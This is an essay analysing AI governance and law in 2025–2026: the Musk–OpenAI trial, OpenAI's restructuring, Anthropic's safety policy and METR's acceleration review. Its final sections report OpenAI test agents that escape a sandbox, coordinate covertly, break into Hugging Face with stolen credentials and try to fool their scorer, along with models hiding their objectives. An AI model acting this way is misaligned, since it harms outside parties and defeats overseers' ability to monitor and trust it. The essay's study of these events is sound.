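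Musk's legal claim depended on what OpenAI's founders had promised, not on his long-standing warnings that AI could be catastrophic. When he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, he had no contract or gift agreement to show Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and relied mainly on emails. In one from 2016, he called powerful technology a "double-edged sword" and gave that as a reason for creating OpenAI. In 2017, after Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI answered with evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit company.

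Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025 because she was unsure whether the emails had created a charitable trust, a legally binding commitment to use the money for a charitable purpose. The emails about the dangers of AI were relevant only as evidence of that commitment, so their usefulness to Musk did not depend on whether AI was actually dangerous.

OpenAI's founding documents stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that an injunction would serve the public interest if a trust existed and the restructuring threatened its purposes, and the judge offered an early trial on that claim. She found that Musk and Shivon Zilis, both former directors, could not bring a separate claim of self-dealing, because California limits such suits to the Attorney General, anyone the Attorney General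 authorizes, and the charity's current members, directors and officers. The Attorney General declined to join Musk's lawsuit.

In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request to decide the main claims without a trial, Law360 reported. Jury selection began in Oakland on April 27. Musk's lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who has warned for years that advanced AI could escape human control. When they asked what he could discuss, the judge said that existential risk, the risk of AI wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its future, was outside the scope of the trial. She also cut off Musk's own testimony on the subject.

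The obstacle here was relevance, which is separate from the screening of experts' methods under Rule 702. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Whether AI might kill everyone has little bearing on whether Altman made Musk a binding promise in 2015, so the limit on Russell's testimony would have made sense even if his forecasting record had been perfect.

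The jury heard Toner and McCauley explain why they had fired Altman, but it never had to decide whether they were right. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on May 18 and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the judge said the evidence on this point was so strong that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot."

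The verdict form, pictured in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI was safe, whether it had abandoned its mission or whether Altman had misled his directors. Neither OpenAI nor its critics can fairly cite the trial as proof on any of those points.

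Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal had become public by early December 2026. An appeal would be difficult to win, because the date by which Musk should have known about the alleged breach is mostly a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

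Time limits for suing could be a serious problem for other people who rely on a company's safety promises. A company may move away from such a promise gradually, over several years and reorganizations. Someone who sues at the first sign may have no injury to show, but if they wait until the danger is obvious, the deadline may have passed while the change still looked minor.

### Whether the directors harmed their own mission

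Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks it was a mistake to give OpenAI's directors the power they had. He and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, make the case in a paper called *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They worry that "mission guardians," directors whose job is to protect a company's purpose even against its investors, can hurt the investors and defeat the purpose as well. Gioino (2026) describes the argument and interviews Fried in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

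Their main precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the license of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever stock by state pension funds followed. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next several months, though the fall may have had other causes too. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand in Israel.

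Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where in his view the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it." He points out that they thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, but Altman still runs it, while the directors most concerned about safety and several leading researchers have left. Fried does not accuse the directors of bad motives or even of doing the wrong thing.

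The harm to investors is easier to assess than the harm to the mission. The dismissal put the planned share sale at risk for five days, but the sale went ahead after Altman returned, and the company's value rose from $86 billion in that sale to $852 billion by the time of the 2026 trial. To show that the directors harmed safety, Fried would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if they had left Altman in place. Safety researchers might have left anyway, and directors who could not rely on what management told them might have achieved little by staying on the board.

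Fried's argument also relies heavily on hindsight, which Delaware judges try to avoid when they assess directors. If OpenAI's directors had ignored complaints from senior executives and a disaster had followed, the complaints would now look like the warnings Boeing's board ignored. He and Reiter have only three companies to study, and the arrangement at the third, Anthropic, had not faced a comparable test when they wrote.

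In an essay for The Economist in May 2024, former directors Toner and McCauley defended the dismissal as a response to Altman's conduct. They argued that governments have to regulate because a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand pressure from profit incentives. Fried would instead give investors more power over guardians, but both sides agree that the board's legal authority was not enough in 2023.

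Fried argues persuasively that guardians are weak when nobody else supports them, but his argument does not show that the directors had bad evidence. They disclosed so little of it that its quality hardly mattered. A finished inquiry that included Altman's answers would have given employees something to assess, and it might have shown before the vote that some of the accusations were wrong. The directors believed that an open inquiry would give Altman time to defeat them, and after what happened in those five days it is hard to say they were wrong.

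### The powers OpenAI accepted in 2025

To restructure, OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general who supervise charities in California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Unlike Musk, the attorneys general did not have to prove that a promise had created a trust, and they could ask for conditions in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement that OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced its own terms the next day.

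The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the change, counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The coalition still regards the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the company's original proposal.

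The most important concession is in OpenAI's charter, which requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, instead of balancing it against stockholders' financial interests as they usually would. A director who voted to release a risky model because a delay would cost too much would be breaking that rule. Evidence of the violation might be in meeting minutes, and nobody would have to prove that the model was likely to cause a catastrophe.

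The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. According to the critics' summary of the agreements, the committee can do this without finding that harm is likely, so it could act on the hypothetical 2% risk that would not be enough for a federal injunction. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

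Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026) welcomes this testimony but notes that the public does not know which models he meant or what had worried the committee. OpenAI has also not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, or explained which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

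Fried doubts that the new directors are more constrained than the old ones. He is probably right about their formal powers, but delaying a model is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive. The committee can also base a delay on test results that the company's engineers can check, whereas in 2023 the directors were asking employees to believe them about private conversations.

Independence is a bigger concern. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe meetings of the corporation's board, but in September 2026 every other nonprofit director also served on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed that at least two directors would serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). With less than two months left, it had not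 named the second.

The corporation must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, so unless OpenAI has given them undisclosed help, they depend on the company's managers for most of what they know about its models, as the directors did in 2023.

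## Anthropic's decision to act on expected danger

OpenAI's directors had to justify firing Altman afterward, to people who had never agreed on what would justify it. An AI company can avoid part of that problem by deciding in advance which capability thresholds will trigger stronger safeguards. This still requires a forecast, for example that a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would eventually lead to an attack. But the company debates the forecast when it writes the policy, before a particular product and its revenue are at stake. The directors then only have to ask whether a model has reached a threshold, which engineers can test.

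The policy also has to specify what happens when the tests are unclear. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has crossed a capability threshold. If the policy requires safeguards only once the company has shown that the model crossed the threshold, the company can release the model without them. The company has to add them if the policy instead requires safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold.

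Anthropic took the more cautious approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its threshold for stronger protections was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a small trial, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had done for earlier models, and it activated AI Safety Level 3 protections without concluding that the model had crossed it. According to Contrary Research, no earlier Anthropic release had required these protections.

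The protections included filters that blocked answers about such weapons and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 to almost everyone who wanted it. A precaution that imposes a fairly small burden is easy to defend under Learned Hand's formula when the possible loss is enormous, and Anthropic did not have to show that an attack was likely.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

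Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy also committed the company to a much more expensive measure, pausing training if a model crossed a threshold until the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and turned several such commitments into public goals, as an anonymous critic describes in *Longitudinal review*.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to make binding commitments alone while competitors moved ahead quickly. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also plans to describe its progress in risk reports subject to external review.

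Anthropic's reasoning resembles the defense a company can raise when a precaution would do little good. If a pause by one developer only lets less careful developers take the lead, it burdens that developer heavily and removes little of the danger. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody ever pauses. The change also left outsiders with less to enforce. A director or a judge can tell whether a company kept a promise to pause training, but would find it much harder to tell whether the company fell short of a goal.

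The new policy depends heavily on the quality of the risk reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work itself.

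### METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed

Anthropic also has a threshold for the danger that AI models could help build better models, which then help even more, so that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards. Anthropic crosses this threshold if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that this means two years' worth of progress in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because they may still have to wait for computers to finish training a model.

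Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. The company sounded less sure in a private version of the report, which METR also read. It put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

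Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have left most readers thinking the company was further from the threshold. METR said Anthropic had understated the acceleration, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR's evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking it had not.

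METR published the review on November 5 together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined the company's data on headcount, computing power, AI use and unreleased models' test scores. They did not try out the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's AI models for the work.

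The central measurement uses an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4.

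Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The speedup on open-ended work is uncertain.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. In informal polls, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

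### The evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, but could not give the figures. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

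Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable to anyone who thinks the industry is already moving too fast, but it also matches the company's commercial interest. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

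METR's judgment still deserves to be taken seriously because it had much better access than outside evaluators usually get, and it criticized Anthropic even though it could lose access later as a result. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But Anthropic controlled more than the publication of evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

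### From observation to expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell stock to the public, so it had to describe this to investors. On October 26 it filed an S-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires before a company's first public sale of stock. In an amendment on November 2, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for faster research. On November 10 it amended the filing again and said it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models" and the general pace of its progress, not anything it had seen in its existing models.

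The day before, Anthropic had said in a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research was heading.

When Anthropic made its May 2025 determination, it did not know whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but the model existed and other people could test it. In November 2026 the company relied on forecasts about models it had not yet released. It had a good reason to use forecasts, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for them will decide late. Waiting for certainty could also take a long time, since METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true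 figure is above or below two. But a threshold is useful largely because it replaces an argument about the future with a test result, and a company that acts on forecasts loses that benefit. Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

A skeptic could add that the determination placed little burden on Anthropic, since it does not require a pause. The company's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behavior by employees and models, and doing more ambitious security research. In November it said it was still evaluating the implications. Faster research may also appeal to investors, so the statement was not purely an admission against the company's interest.

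A threshold for overall speed can also miss a large contribution from AI. Suppose another developer's models keep improving at a steady rate, but only because AI does more and more of the research while progress from other sources slows. That company would be below a threshold based on speed but possibly above one based on AI's share of the research, so its directors would need to ask about both.

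### What a director, an investor or a judge could do with the finding

Anthropic's directors can see the evidence despite the redactions, because they can ask for the data that METR saw and question the researchers who produced it. If the directors then decided to slow down, the business judgment rule would protect them even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

Directors would take a greater risk by ignoring this finding than by ignoring a public letter about AI, because Anthropic made the finding itself, under its own policy. A stockholder could argue that it was a red flag, but would have a harder time identifying something the directors were then obliged to do. California's rule that developers must follow their published frameworks may not help the stockholder, because a company whose framework consists mostly of goals can do very little without clearly violating it.

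Investors would have a different kind of claim. People who buy stock in a public offering can sue over a materially misleading statement in the final version of the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's determination is mostly an opinion about the future. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, but that the opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. So it might be enough for an investor to show that Anthropic's private forecasts showed a much greater acceleration than its public description implied, without proving that research had doubled in speed.

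The final filing can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned that privacy failures might occur when it allegedly already knew of one. In its original S-1, Anthropic said that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later the company added that this had happened before. Whatever its reason for the change, the later version is much safer in court.

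A judge could not rely on much of METR's published report in its redacted form. In a federal lawsuit, an expert normally has to disclose the data behind an opinion so that the other side can challenge it, and METR could not do that while the redactions remained. But the judge could order Anthropic to hand over the evidence and restrict who could see it, as judges often do with trade secrets. The redactions are therefore a bigger obstacle at the start of a case, when a plaintiff has to survive a motion to dismiss and usually has only public information. Congress could also subpoena the evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed.

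Even with every figure available, a plaintiff would only have proved that research was moving faster. The plaintiff would still have to show that faster research was likely to cause harm, and METR had found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

### What Anthropic told investors about danger and control

Anthropic told investors much more about danger than companies usually do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. The length proves little, because lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of, but some of the content is unusual. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding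 their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warned it could lose some visibility into its own operations as its models do more of the work.

Anthropic also warned in the filing that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is a good argument for rules that apply before harm occurs, because a company that can neither insure against a loss nor pay for it has less financial reason to prevent it.

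Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or never release a model if evaluations showed that more testing was needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position and its customer relationships (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he notes that Anthropic also told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. A stockholder who opposed a delay could quote that statement to the directors.

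Public stockholders would have little power to overrule those directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

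This arrangement protects a cautious board from impatient investors, but less well from the company's own managers and staff. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Managers and employees brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, though they had no formal vote there. The Trust also depends on good information. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, its trustees could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not done so. Such a review would be one way to check management's account of the danger.

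### Why an early warning helps a cautious board

Suppose Anthropic goes public and then delays an important model because of a worrying test, and its share price falls by a fifth. Delaware law would probably protect the directors whether or not the S-1 had warned of this risk. Investors could instead bring a securities suit, arguing that the company had led them to expect steady releases. The warning would be most useful there, because investors cannot easily claim they were misled about a risk the company disclosed before they bought.

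A specific warning is especially valuable in an initial public offering, because Congress excluded statements made in connection with one from the special protection it gave many forward-looking statements. The company can still rely on a separate doctrine, developed by judges, that a forecast does not mislead investors if clear, specific warnings come with it. Under that doctrine, "We may withhold a model if our evaluations show that it needs more testing" would help the company much more than a general remark that AI is risky.

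The warning can also affect who buys the stock and at what price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because the company is a public benefit corporation. Those investors would have less reason to complain about a delay, since the price they paid would already reflect that risk. OpenAI's investors and employees knew in general terms that the nonprofit's board put its mission first, but nobody had told them what kind of evidence would lead it to act.

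None of this obliges Anthropic to be cautious. The company told investors that it *may* delay a model and that its models could cause a catastrophe, so investors would find it hard to claim surprise if either happened. People injured by a model never agreed to those terms, and they could use the same warnings as evidence that Anthropic foresaw the harm.

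## The Hugging Face intrusion as evidence inside OpenAI and against it

Anthropic's November 2026 finding about its own research depended on forecasts of models it had not yet released, whereas OpenAI's managers had an accident to respond to. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction) got out of an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anyone who argued that an AI company's agents might attack a stranger's computers had until then been making a prediction, but could now point to a dated incident with logs and a victim.

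### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. It had left out some of the safeguards that its commercial products have, to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and some of those agents began looking for ways to cheat.

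On July 8, agents got past the controls and onto the internet, where they found login credentials that other people had left exposed. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into the company's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report that the agents ran their own code there and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets, but that its investigation found no effect on anything else it hosts for customers. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days.

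OpenAI invited METR, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and sent more than 70,000 of them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

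The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the answer improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and most of them joined anyway.

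OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, saying the agents were looking for the solutions online. METR's version is more worrying for anyone who relies on test results, because an agent that learns to fool the scorer could spoil every result, whereas stealing an answer spoils only one.

METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions about the agents' behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI also limited the dates the investigators could examine. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report, but METR said that, apart from redactions METR had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent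 investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that such an inquiry should not be called independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

That criticism is fair about the terms, but METR's figures come from more than a thousand full transcripts and are probably close to right. The bigger limitation, which Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. METR therefore reports a great deal about what the agents did but almost nothing about whether OpenAI had been careless, which is what a court would most want to know.

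OpenAI and California disagree about how OpenAI learned of the intrusion. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and that the next day its staff connected it to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. California says OpenAI learned of the problem when Hugging Face told it. On either account, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days before anyone at OpenAI knew. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called keeping track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in an interview for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

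### The warnings before July 8

Agents at OpenAI had been behaving in similar ways for two months. Most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own technical report, so a court can treat it as an admission by the company.

In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a service OpenAI used to supply them with software. By May 26, some had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to that run and saw that its agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

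The agents carried on until they overloaded the service on July 4. This time the responders found that agents had taken it over. They shut it down, preserved the evidence and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the next day agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realize in early July that the message board existed or that it mattered. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

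A stockholder who sued OpenAI's directors for ignoring a red flag would have trouble using the events of May and June as evidence unless the warnings had reached the board. The company has less protection because courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. The on-call staff's decision on June 27 could therefore count against OpenAI even if no executive heard about it.

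OpenAI had also seen trouble outside its test environments. On July 20 it published an account of a model, built to work for long periods, that had pursued "misaligned actions" while employees were using it inside the company. Before returning the model to use, OpenAI replayed some of those situations with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything it missed to be low in severity. A plaintiff would want to know how much of this the people running ExploitGym knew by July 7.

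### Two pauses in training

OpenAI's managers reacted much more strongly once another company had been hurt. They blocked ExploitGym on July 20. By July 25 they had stopped all work with the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. (METR and Redwood attributed only about 5% of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol.)

On August 18 OpenAI announced a more expensive step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also left its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and testing.

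OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause: the intrusion, and early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity in its published safety policy. The two reasons supported each other, since a company whose models have just broken out of a test has more to fear from a model that is better at breaking out. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the managers would have paused because of the intrusion alone.

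The change in monitoring may be better evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the intrusion. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs and tests in which models could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A company can announce a two-week pause partly for show, but it has much less reason to accept a large continuing expense that customers never see.

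A separate and much smaller incident triggered the second pause. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also linked the decision to other incidents. The pause ended on October 1.

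OpenAI said that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Only the first assumption failed. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack.

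So an agent that reached one chatbot in September caused a broader stoppage than agents that had taken over an internal service in June. OpenAI judged the September incident less serious, but by then it had written down what it was relying on, and the incident contradicted that. In June the on-call staff apparently had to decide for themselves how much strange behavior to tolerate.

Neither pause affected ChatGPT or the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming work and later released Astra. An updated version of Astra was its strongest public model by December. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal opinion on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the intrusion was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people will get. A few weeks of repairs and a permanent increase in monitoring look like a reasonable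 response if the main problem was a badly sealed test environment, but much less adequate if the main problem is that nobody knows how to train a highly capable model that does not do this sort of thing. The events of July are consistent with both explanations, and OpenAI's managers responded mostly to the first problem, which they could address quickly.

The pauses would help OpenAI's directors in a Delaware court. After July 20, the intrusion could count as a red flag, much as the Lion Air crash did for Boeing's board. But OpenAI stopped the test, paused training twice and brought in outside investigators, so stockholders would struggle to argue that nobody responded, whatever they thought of the response.

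### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The suit relies on California's computer crime statute, the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and a new section of the Civil Code on harm caused by AI.

The computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, punishes people who knowingly access computers or take data without permission, and it lets a computer's owner sue for losses. Hugging Face would qualify as an owner, but an advocacy group whose computers nobody accessed would not. The UCL also prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law.

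The California Supreme Court held in the Aetna case that an organization can meet the UCL's requirement of lost money or property if it spent its own resources countering the practice it is suing over, not counting the cost of the lawsuit. LASST would probably need to show something similar. Even if LASST won, it could obtain only an injunction and the return of money, because private plaintiffs can't obtain damages or penalties under the UCL.

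It would be harder to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI says that it did not intend the attack. METR found that the agents recognized they were doing something they should not, but an agent is not a person whom the statute can punish, and courts have not settled whether a company "knows" what its AI system has written in its reasoning. LASST would have a stronger argument based on what OpenAI's staff knew. They had seen agents get onto the internet without permission in May, and they let the tests continue. That is good evidence that they knew the agents could get out, but weaker evidence that they knew the agents were using other people's credentials to enter other people's computers.

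Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that the agents chose on their own to attack Hugging Face.

The section forces the argument back to the people who designed and supervised the test, but it does not make the company automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. In practice, the permitted and forbidden arguments may be hard to separate. A defendant cannot argue that "the agents did this by themselves" but can argue that "no reasonable company would have expected agents to do this," and a defense lawyer can support the second argument with much of the same evidence as the first.

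### California's complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI in September and served a subpoena the day after LASST sued. On November 16 he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation it controls in San Francisco Superior Court. His office had negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.

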